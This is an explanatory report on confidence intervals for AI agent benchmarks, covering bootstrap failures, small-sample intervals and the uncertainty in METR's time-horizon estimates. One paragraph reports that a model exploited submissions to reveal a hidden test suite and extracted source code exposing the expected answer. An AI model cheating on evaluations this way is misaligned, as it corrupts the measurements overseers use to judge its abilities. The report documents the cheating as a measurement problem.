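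### Athreya's result

If task values have a finite variance, the clusters eventually merge as a benchmark grows, because every task's share of the total shrinks fast enough. *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* (Athreya, 1987) proved that the ordinary bootstrap can fail when the variance is infinite, however large the sample.

Athreya's theorem covers heavy-tailed values, such as those from a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent α between 1 and 2. For these values, the sample average, suitably rescaled, converges to a stable law, the heavy-tailed counterpart of the normal curve. Athreya showed that the bootstrap fails to reproduce this law from a single sample, because the distribution of resampled averages depends on which sample was drawn, even as the sample grows. Two evaluators could each draw a million tasks from the same population and still get bootstrap distributions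 of different shapes.

At α = 1.5, one extra copy of the largest task in a resample shifts the average by about $n^{-1/3}$, which is as large as the typical error in the average. A resample leaves that task out about 37% of the time at any sample size, so the clusters never become negligible compared with the error.

*Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proves that even a very mild version of the bootstrap works with probability one only if the variance is finite. Real price lists have a maximum price, so their variance is finite and the bootstrap would work with enough tasks. With a few hundred tasks at very unequal prices, though, the highest-priced ones can still dominate the resamples.

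One remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, in which each resample draws fewer tasks (m) than the benchmark contains (n). As n grows, m also grows, but m/n shrinks toward zero. With 100 draws from 10,000 tasks, the task with the largest score appears in only about 1% of resamples, so it no longer affects the whole bootstrap distribution. Athreya considered this correction, as Arcones notes in a later study of different resample sizes.

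The analyst then has to convert the spread at m tasks into a spread at n tasks, and the conversion depends on the unknown tail exponent α. Going from 20 tasks to 100 means dividing the spread by 1.7 if α is 1.5, but by only 1.3 if α is 1.2. Methods based on such subsamples also give much wider confidence sets than the ordinary bootstrap, as Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2013) note in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*. The extra width is a drawback for an agent benchmark with only 100 tasks.

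A studentized interval divides each resample's deviation from the original score by that resample's own standard error, then uses the percentiles of these ratios in place of the usual 1.96. This helps with moderate skew because a resample that misses a valuable success has both a low average and a small standard error. Its ratio is therefore strongly negative, which raises the upper end of the interval.

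Studentizing fails when every value in a resample is the same, because it divides by the resample's standard error, which is then zero. If the variance is infinite, a studentized bootstrap still needs resamples smaller than the data set, but the analyst no longer has to estimate α.

### Five failures on the large tasks

Suppose an agent in the 95-and-5 benchmark passes all 95 tasks worth $100 and fails all five worth $10,000. It earns $9,500 of the $59,500 available, or 16%.

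If a resample contains k large tasks, its score is

$$\frac{100(100-k)}{100(100-k)+10{,}000k} = \frac{100-k}{100+99k}$$

The number of large tasks in a resample averages five but varies. The 95% interval runs from 8%, when a resample contains ten large tasks, to 50%, when it contains one. All of this spread comes from the mix of tasks. Every copy of a large task is a failure, so the interval doesn't include any uncertainty about whether the agent could pass one.

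An analyst who treats the mix of small and large tasks as fixed would resample within value bands, drawing 95 tasks from the small ones and five from the large ones. Every resample then scores exactly 16%, so the interval has zero width.

Five failures are much weaker evidence than that. If the agent's chance of passing a random large task is p, it fails n independent ones with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

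$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For n = 5, the bound is 45%. The small tasks contribute 16 points to the score, and the large ones could contribute up to 38 points (0.84 × 45). The agent's expected score could therefore be as high as 54%.

| Large tasks, all failed | Upper bound on success probability | Upper bound on score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 54% |
| 10 | 26% | 38% |
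| 20 | 14% | 28% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 21% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 18% |

The last column keeps the large tasks' share of the value at 84% and assumes the agent passes every small task. For large n, the bound on the success probability is about 3/n.

For claims about the task population, n is the number of large tasks, not attempts. If the agent failed each of the five large tasks ten times, the evaluator would know that it rarely passes those five, but the agent might still pass up to 45% of other large tasks every time. If all five belonged to one family and always succeeded or failed together, n would effectively be 1 and the bound would rise to 95%.

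The ordinary bootstrap's upper end of 50% is close to the correct 54% only because of the prices in this example. If the large tasks were worth $1 million each, the score would be 0.2% and resampling tasks would give an interval from 0.1% to 1%. The exact upper bound would still be about 45%.

*AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of space-mission planning, has five test cases in each of seven families, and one agent scored 0.00 on three of the families. A bootstrap over the five cases in one of those families gives an interval from zero to zero. The paper's appendix warns that such an interval does not establish zero performance on unseen cases. By the exact bound, the agent could have up to a 45% chance of a non-zero score on a new case in any one of those families.

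### Intervals for small benchmarks

The normal-curve formula also gives an interval of zero width when an agent passes everything or fails everything. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) examined how often intervals from this formula are wrong. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies using the normal curve for averages of many results, and Miller had recommended standard errors based on it.

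In their simplest experiment, they drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal curve contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. These intervals contained it less often on smaller data sets, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

Part of the failure comes from zero-width intervals, which almost never contain the true rate. The bootstrap produces one whenever a data set is all passes or all failures. When true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every number of passes from 0 to N is equally likely, so a fraction 2/(N + 1) of data sets are all passes or all failures. That fraction is half at 3 questions, 18% at 10 and 2% at 100.

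Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for a single pass rate. The Wilson interval contains every success probability for which the observed pass rate would be within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error at that probability instead of at the observed rate. With $\hat p$ as the observed pass rate and z = 1.96, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

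The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the exact calculation for zero successes to any number of passes, usually allowing a 2.5% chance of error on each side. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but tends to be wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all success probabilities as equally plausible. After s passes in n tasks, the success probability follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

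Anglin proposes fixing the bootstrap by adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure before resampling. In simulations with 10 to 250 independent observations, this kept coverage at or above about 95%, while the ordinary percentile interval rarely reached 95% coverage when the true rate was 95%. The next table shows each method applied to the five failed large tasks.

| Method | Success probability on large tasks | Score, if all small tasks pass |
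|---|---|---|
| Normal curve or percentile bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 16% to 16% |
| Wilson | 0% to 43% | 16% to 52% |
| Bootstrap with one added pass and failure | 0% to 43% | 16% to 52% |
| Bayesian, uniform starting point | 0.4% to 46% | 16% to 55% |
| Clopper–Pearson, two-sided | 0% to 52% | 16% to 60% |

The Clopper–Pearson figure is higher than the 45% derived earlier because it allows a 2.5% error on the upper side instead of 5%. The other methods differ by a few points, but this matters much less than using any of them instead of a zero-width interval.

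When questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage at every size Bowyer and colleagues tested. They generated the data from the same model that the Bayesian method assumes, which favours it. When they tested it with wrong assumptions, its coverage was still generally at least as good as that of intervals based on the normal curve.

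They accept that the normal curve works well with thousands of questions, but deliberately give no sample size at which it becomes safe. They argue that the alternatives are about as easy to use and perform no worse on large benchmarks.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) is the closest thing to a published reply, and it disputes one of the remedies but not the diagnosis. Arawjo finds that Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same pass-or-fail tasks deteriorates beyond about 125 tasks. The Bonett–Price interval, an adjusted version of the normal-curve formula, had better worst-case coverage and produced fewer false positives.

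Arawjo also advises against using the bootstrap below 100 tasks. On pass-or-fail data, the percentile interval's coverage was 69% with 15 tasks and 91% with 100. The studentized bootstrap did worse, while the Wilson interval's coverage stayed near 95%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) adopts the Bayesian approach and proves that, with a uniform prior, it ranks models in the same order as their average scores, so switching methods changes the error bars but not the ranking.

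These simulations do not weight tasks by value. For a weighted score, a practical approximation is to replace n in the Wilson formula with the effective number of tasks. Anglin makes a similar substitution for texts grouped by author. On the 95-and-5 benchmark, where the effective number is 7, a score of 16% gets an interval from 3% to 53%. With $1 million tasks, the interval runs from 0% to 44%, close to the exact bound that the bootstrap missed.

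The lower end of 3% is too low because this agent passed every small task. The formula uses only the total score, so it doesn't account for this. Separate intervals for small and large tasks are better when results by task are available.

### What published error bars show

Many developers' charts do not make clear which interval they show. Arawjo's blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* describes several cases. Scale AI reports a mean plus or minus an unlabelled figure, which its full leaderboard calls only a "range". Epoch AI's interactive chart labels its bars as standard errors in only two of its views. Arawjo found only one developer or evaluator, METR, that clearly labelled its error bars as 95% intervals.

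An error bar of one standard error each way covers the true value about 68% of the time when the normal curve applies, and roughly doubling it gives a 95% interval. Arawjo cites a survey of 445 benchmark papers in which only 16% ran any statistical test.

Anthropic labels some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without giving the confidence level or specifying whether the bars are intervals or standard errors. The wording suggests that Anthropic resampled attempts and kept the problems fixed. If so, the bars show how repeatable the score is on those problems, and a reader who applies them to similar work elsewhere will be overconfident.

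*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents on 30 machine-learning tasks. Its main table gives scores to three decimal places without error bars, but an appendix estimates uncertainty by resampling tasks within categories, and separates the effect of task choice from variation between runs. Some categories have only two or three tasks. With two, a resample can contain only both tasks or one of them twice, so the interval for that category is little more than the two results.

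*FlyAOC*, a test of extracting facts about fruit-fly genes from scientific papers, labels its error bars as 95% intervals and states that it resampled genes. This information is particularly useful because genes with more recorded facts count for more in the score. A reader who knew the number of facts per gene could calculate the effective number of genes and judge whether the bootstrap is reasonable.

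### Choosing an interval

A bootstrap over tasks is reasonable when the benchmark has at least 100 independent tasks, the largest weights are small, and the heavily weighted tasks include a good number of both passes and failures. In other cases, the best way to compute the interval depends on the score.

| Type of score | Interval to use |
|---|---|
| Pass rate on these tasks only | Resample attempts within each task, with at least five attempts per task |
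| Equally weighted pass rate, one attempt per task | Wilson |
| Equally weighted pass rate, several attempts per task | Average the attempts at each task, then resample tasks; below 100 tasks, use Wilson with an effective sample size |
| Pass rate on tasks from related families | Resample families if there are at least 20, and preferably 50; otherwise widen the interval by a design effect from earlier results |
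| Value-weighted share | Separate Wilson or exact intervals for small and large tasks, combined using their shares of the value |
| Profit with no upper or lower limit | Show every attempt, and state the largest gain or loss that any interval assumes |

In the third row, the effective sample size is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ divided by the estimated variance of the score. The effective sample size is 147 in the earlier example of 100 tasks with five attempts each. If every attempt passed or every attempt failed, the calculation gives zero divided by zero, so the analyst should use the number of tasks instead.

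A quick check can also catch a bad interval for a value-weighted share. The analyst switches the result on the largest task between pass and fail, then recalculates the score. If the agent could plausibly have got the other result and the new score falls outside the interval, the interval is too narrow to use. Passing this check is not enough to make an interval trustworthy, because the benchmark may lack the largest tasks in the population.

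## Why are time-horizon estimates so uncertain for the strongest agents?

METR's time horizon gives long tasks no extra weight, but for the strongest agents it still depends on a few dozen long tasks. METR's corrected 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to 66 hours.

### From pass rates to a horizon

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks. It has 66 short software tasks, 157 mostly longer tasks from the HCAST collection, and five research-engineering problems from RE-Bench. The tasks form about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks each. In METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry explains how METR turns the results into a time horizon.

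METR first needs a human completion time for every task. It pays skilled professionals to do the task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks lack usable times. For those, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

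Each agent then attempts each task six to eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half. If β is 0.6, the agent has about a 60% chance on tasks half as long as its horizon and a 40% chance on tasks twice as long.

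The fitting program finds the h and β that make the observed results most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The 80% horizon on the same curve is $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

METR calculates the confidence interval by resampling task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refitting the curve each time. About 80 families is a reasonable number for a bootstrap, but only 31 tasks take a person eight hours or more, so at most 31 families contain a task that long.

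### Why passing an easy task can shorten the horizon

Suppose a benchmark has 100 independent tasks with equal weights, and an agent attempts each one once.

| Human time | Tasks | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 | 29 |
| 4 minutes | 20 | 19 |
| 15 minutes | 15 | 14 |
| 1 hour | 15 | 13 |
| 4 hours | 12 | 8 |
| 16 hours | 8 | 4 |

The logistic curve for these results crosses 50% at about 19 hours. The next table shows the effect of changing a single result, and compares the horizon with a time-weighted total. That total is the share of all the human hours that comes from tasks the agent passed.

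| Change | Time horizon | Time-weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 hours | 58% |
| One more 16-hour task passed | 35 hours | 66% |
| One fewer 16-hour task passed | 12 hours | 50% |
| The failed 1-minute task passed | 14 hours | 58% |

Changing the result on one 16-hour task moves the time-weighted total by 8 points, the task's weight, and either nearly doubles the estimated time horizon or cuts it by more than a third.

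The last row has no counterpart in a value-weighted score, where an extra pass can never lower the total. Here, passing one more trivial task takes five hours off the horizon. The reason lies in the two conditions that the best-fitting curve has to satisfy:

$$\sum_i w_i(s_i-p_i)=0, \qquad \sum_i w_i(s_i-p_i)\ln t_i=0$$

where $s_i$ is the observed pass rate on task i and $p_i$ is the rate on the curve. The curve has to match the overall number of passes and also how those passes are spread over short and long tasks. A failure on a one-minute task pulls down the left end of the curve. To keep the totals right, the curve has to be higher at the other end, so it becomes shallower and reaches 50% later. Turning that failure into a pass makes the curve steeper again, with β rising from about 0.53 to 0.66.

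The uncertainty also depends on where the horizon lies among the tasks. A task provides the most information about the curve when its success probability is near 50%, and almost none when the agent is nearly certain to pass. Let each task's information be p(1 − p), I the total, c the average of ln t weighted by information, and J the sum of squared distances from c, weighted the same way. For independent tasks with one attempt each, the standard error of ln h is approximately

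$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{1}{I}+\frac{(\ln h-c)^2}{J}}$$

The second term under the root grows as the horizon moves away from the middle of the informative tasks. With these 100 tasks and β = 0.6, the 95% interval for an agent with a one-hour horizon extends by a factor of about 2.5 in each direction. For a 16-hour horizon, the factor is 5.6. The interval is wider for the stronger agent because nearly all the informative tasks are on one side of its horizon.

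### The published intervals

METR's estimates for leading Claude models had very wide intervals throughout the first half of 2026.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | about 14.5 h | 6 to 98 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6, after the March correction | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

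The Opus 4.5 figure came from METR's earlier suite of 170 tasks, of which 14 took eight hours or more. In its January note on the method's limits, METR describes error bars of about a factor of two in each direction as typical of earlier models, but the upper end for Opus 4.5 is more than four times the estimate. Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, to 31, which tightened the upper ends of the intervals. But the next model, Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon near the top of the new suite's range of task lengths.

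Barry's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope (β) of about 0.6. With that slope, the curve predicts 56% success on eight-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks, and no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. METR therefore had no tasks on which this agent would be expected to fail nearly every time, and so no data on the task length at which its success rate approaches zero.

A shallow curve also turns small errors in the pass rate into large errors in the horizon. At this slope, a pass rate 10 points higher near the horizon would double the estimated horizon. Even if all 31 long tasks were independent, a pass rate near 50% on them would have a 95% interval of about ±18 points.

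The intervals are lopsided because tasks of one to eight hours limit how low the horizon can plausibly be, while nothing limits how high it can be. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task and comes from extending the logistic curve into a range where METR had no data.

The March 2026 correction fixed a mistake in METR's curve fitting. The code had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to shorten the 50% horizon for weak agents and lengthen it for strong ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by about two and a half hours, and the upper end of its interval fell by 32 hours, even though no task result changed.

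In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Cotra pointed out that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the estimates of how long humans take on the very long tasks are more often guesses.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. The suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and only some of those can be longer than 16 hours. The confidence interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, measured as the ratio of upper to lower bound, but that doesn't make it a better measurement. A bootstrap refits the same type of curve to the same tasks, so it cannot show how the agent would do on a 60-hour task or whether a logistic curve would still fit.

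Scoring decisions also matter more when each long task has so much influence. METR (2026) found in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that the horizon depended heavily on how cheating was scored. Some of the agent's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed a hidden test suite, and in another task the agent extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The detected cheating rate was higher than for any public model METR had tested with the same harness. Counting such attempts as passes, counting them as failures or excluding them can give three different horizons, and the bootstrap interval around each would not include the uncertainty from that choice.

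### How far Opus 4.6 moves under other analyses

After finding the penalty mistake, Barry tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Most of the tests were on Opus 4.6, which was then the agent closest to saturating the task suite.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a pass | about 9 h |
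| Use one slope for all agents | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjust for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Drop the public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Drop the public tasks and adjust for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The second row applies the example of the failed one-minute task to a real model. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The changed record is strictly better than the real one, but the horizon fell by a quarter, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

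The logistic curve is sensitive to failures on easy tasks because it predicts near-certain success on them. Maximum-likelihood fitting penalizes a failure with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,000 ten times as heavily as one with a predicted probability of 1 in 2. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, for reasons that may have little to do with their ability on long ones, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve.

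Barry tried several remedies. One caps the success probability at 99.5%, so that an occasional slip affects the fit less. Others replace the logistic curve with one that approaches 100% more slowly, or minimise squared errors instead of maximising likelihood. Some drop the fixed shape and average the results of tasks of similar length. Across the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. The estimates for most other agents changed less.

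To compare the curves, Barry left out one task family at a time and predicted the agent's results on it from the rest. The curve with one slope for all agents predicted best. This is a fairly strong argument for the shorter horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, because a separate slope for each agent seems to add more noise than information. However, this kind of test can't check the curves on tasks longer than those in the suite.

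A few tasks can substantially change a strong agent's estimated time horizon. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench. Leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 10% for most agents, but cuts it by 40% for Opus 4.6. Four RE-Bench tasks account for nearly all of that drop. Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts at each of them, whereas Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at three and 86% at the fourth.

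Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the published tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Barry thinks Opus 4.6 passed them because RE-Bench consists of optimisation problems, at which it is unusually good. If so, the passes are legitimate, but four tasks of a type that suits the agent added almost five hours to its horizon. Four more tasks of a type it does poorly on could just as easily have taken hours off.

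Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the horizon inside the published interval, and each change in the table does so when made alone. But nearly all of the changes lower the horizon, and together they bring it to the bottom of the interval. Combining the 99.5% cap, private tasks only and the noise adjustment gives 5 hours 9 minutes, just below the lower end of 5.3 hours. None of these tests supports a figure near 66 hours.

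### Errors in the human times

METR fits its curve as if the human time for each task were known exactly. Barry compared repeated human attempts at the same tasks and found that 80% of individual times were within about a factor of three of the task's typical time. Expert estimates were slightly less accurate, with 80% within a factor of four.

Errors in the recorded human times flatten the curve, making success appear to depend less on task length than it does. If a task recorded as eight hours really takes a human two, an agent that passes it gets credit for an eight-hour task. When a recorded time is too short, failing the task looks like failing at easy work. The longest tasks in the suite are also subject to a selection effect, because tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high.

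Analysts can't remove the noise in the human times directly, so Barry used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation) to estimate the horizon without it. The analyst makes many copies of the data with extra noise in the human times, refits the curve to each copy, and records how the horizon changes as the noise increases. Extending that trend back to zero noise gives the estimate.

For Opus 4.6, the resulting horizon is 36% shorter than the original estimate. Barry warns against relying on the exact figure, because in the simulations, adding noise about as large as the real noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. In a simpler test, capping human times at eight hours shortened recent models' horizons by only 10–15%, so greatly overestimated times on the longest tasks don't fully explain the long horizons.

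*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the same weakness in November and found errors that could go the other way. METR's human times leave out people who failed. Someone who gives up on a task after six hours would probably have needed more than six hours to finish it. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to task difficulty, so the true correction may be smaller.

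Including random uncertainty in the human times widened ErnestScribbler's intervals by only 14%, because the errors on different tasks partly cancel. An error shared across all tasks is more serious, and adding tasks would not reduce it. If the people METR timed were consistently slower or faster than the intended expert by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

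### Three critiques and what they change

*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, December 2025) objected that only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models, so one or two extra passes would lengthen the horizon considerably. This is correct, and Barry's RE-Bench result illustrates it well. But METR's intervals include this uncertainty, so the critique applies mainly to people who quote the horizon without the interval.

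shash42 also argued that most tasks in this range were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning jobs, which developers deliberately train their models to do. An interval cannot account for that, because it describes other tasks of the same kind. METR accepts that its horizons apply mostly to software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons.

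Jonas Moss argued in a February 2026 Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data that the data cannot distinguish between different growth trajectories and that the 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten. Estimates of 80% horizons can differ because of the definition alone, since tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 12-hour horizon, with a β of 0.6 across all tasks but 1.2 among tasks that are typical for their length. It then has an 80% chance of completing a typical 3.8-hour task. For a task picked at random, its chance reaches 80% only at 1.2 hours, because some short tasks are unusually hard.

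METR's curve, fitted to all tasks together, estimates the second figure. Barry's alternative curves changed the 80% horizon of recent models by at most a factor of about two, so a tenfold error seems unlikely under METR's own definition. The point about trajectories is stronger. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but the newest points, which would show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, have the widest intervals.

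Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 26 models in October 2026 and questioned the assumption that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve called a spline. They also fitted an item-response model, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each agent's ability together. Both approaches use one curve for all the agents, so results from strong and weak agents together determine how difficulty changes with task length.

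They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On average, their models predicted held-out families better than the straight-line version did on all 12 measures. Some estimates for agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes fell outside METR's intervals, so those intervals understated the uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

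For the strongest agents, the spline, the item-response model and the straight line nearly coincide. This agreement suggests that a more flexible curve cannot make up for the lack of long tasks. It is consistent with Barry's finding that giving Opus 4.6 its own slope lengthens its estimated horizon, because all three models share one slope across agents. Nguyen and Fithian add that nobody can assume the straight line will still hold for tasks longer than today's.

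The analysis also shows that repeated attempts at the same task add little information. If attempts were independent, the straight-line model would predict that an agent either passes all its attempts at a task or fails all of them in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%.

### Why the trend is firmer than any point on it

ErnestScribbler found that the leading horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even though individual horizons could be off by a factor of two. This is possible because the trend depends on ratios between horizons. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every horizon is also twice as long as it should be, which moves all the points on a logarithmic chart up by the same amount and leaves the slope unchanged.

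Independent errors also partly cancel when a trend is fitted across agents. Suppose 12 agents are released two months apart, horizons truly double every four months, and each estimate has an independent 95% interval of a factor of two in either direction. The standard error of the slope is then about 0.021 doublings per month, against a true slope of 0.25. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 3.4 to 4.8 months, even though we could not tell whether a given agent's horizon is 6 hours or 12.

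Testing two agents on the same tasks helps in a similar way. METR said in its January note that error bars are a bit smaller for relative comparisons than for single horizons. But it bootstraps each agent separately, so readers cannot work out the uncertainty of a comparison from the two published intervals.

An error that grows with task length distorts the trend. If the first of the 12 horizons were correct and the last were twice its true length, with the error increasing steadily in between, a measured doubling time of 4 months would correspond to a true one of 4.9. ErnestScribbler names one such bias that the available data cannot rule out. METR may have given its harder tasks to more capable people, who finish faster. The human times for long tasks would then be too short relative to the rest, and the true trend would be faster than the measured one. The selection effect in Barry's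 analysis would make the true trend slower than the measured one, because it exaggerates the horizons of only the latest agents.

The trend is also less certain for the newest agents than it is overall. Their time-horizon estimates all depend on the same few long tasks, so the errors are shared and don't average out as they do in the example. A change in the estimated doubling time over the last two or three models could therefore come from a handful of tasks.

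The doubling time also depends on the period. Cotra estimated that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and in January 2026 used that trend, adjusted upward for a possible acceleration, to forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By February, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Despite that wide interval, Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative, because the whole sequence of models supported a faster pace.

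### Longer tasks and estimated times

METR updated its time-horizon chart on 20 November 2026 with a second-generation task suite, TH2. The new suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities that are getting harder to measure as they grow.

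Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have time horizons of about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon of frontier models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The old task suite only went up to 30 hours, so METR could not have supported a 40-hour estimate without new tasks.

Longer tasks address the main statistical weakness of the old estimates. With tasks on both sides of the horizon, researchers can see where success falls below 50%, and the upper end of the interval no longer depends entirely on extrapolation. But most human times in the new suite are estimates, because paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be very expensive.

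Barry's figures suggest that if experts estimate week-long tasks as well as they estimated the shorter ones, 80% of their estimates will be within a factor of four of the actual time. With 30 independent tasks near the horizon, random errors of that size would shift the average length by less than a factor of 1.5, which is small compared with the old intervals. The greater danger is that experts consistently overestimate or underestimate very long tasks. METR checked its earlier estimates against the times of people who had finished the same tasks, but few people will have finished the new ones. If any bias in the estimates doesn't grow with task length, the working-week figure is therefore likely to be less reliable than the doubling time.

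Work that requires judgement is harder still to put on this scale. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR has only a few such tasks, so it cannot predict how quickly models will improve at them. When METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it used five tasks, including one that tested conceptual argument. Tasks like these need human scorers, who can disagree, and this adds error that automatically scored software tasks largely avoid.

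Horizons on everyday work appear to be much shorter. OpenAI acknowledged in November that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. Faisal also reports an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam of internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam put the 80% horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. The comparison is rough, since the companies' tasks and scoring differ from METR's. Still, these gaps are larger than the distance from METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 to either end of its confidence interval. That interval applies only to METR's suite and isn't meant to account for such gaps.

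## How can a score be made more precise without hundreds of new long tasks?

Hundreds of new long tasks would make most skewed scores precise, but few evaluators can afford them. They can spend less by choosing task lengths more carefully, getting more information from each attempt, or using results from other tasks and agents. Each method relies on an assumption, and several improve the ranking of agents but not the estimate of how capable each one is.

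### What a long task costs

Creating tasks is the most expensive and difficult part of measuring time horizons, METR researcher David Rein says in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. In an early bounty programme, METR offered $60 an hour, with a $200 minimum, for putting a hard debugging problem into its format.

Timing human experts adds to the cost. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Timing one person on each of a hundred such tasks would cost at least $800,000. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, because many would have to quit their jobs.

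Timing people on METR's original suite of 170 tasks, most of them much shorter, already cost over $150,000. One of the paper's authors gave that figure in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, and said the team made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. Expert estimates are cheaper but can be wrong. The contributor found that METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of one task and 10 hours for the hard version.

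Running the tasks is usually cheaper. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that the median fee for testing one agent ranged from $22 to $276 across seven agent benchmarks. The most expensive single run cost $2,829. Staff time adds to these fees. METR needs one to two weeks for the roughly 1,000 attempts in an evaluation, partly because people have to repair broken tasks and review suspected cheating.

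### Choosing how many tasks of each length

A random sample of tasks contains few of the large ones that dominate a value-weighted score. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the task population into bands by length or value and choosing how many tasks to take from each.

Let band h hold a share $W_h$ of the total value, and let $S_h$ be the standard deviation of outcomes within it. With $n_h$ equally valuable tasks from each band, the score is the sum of each band's pass rate times $W_h$, and its variance is

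$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}$$

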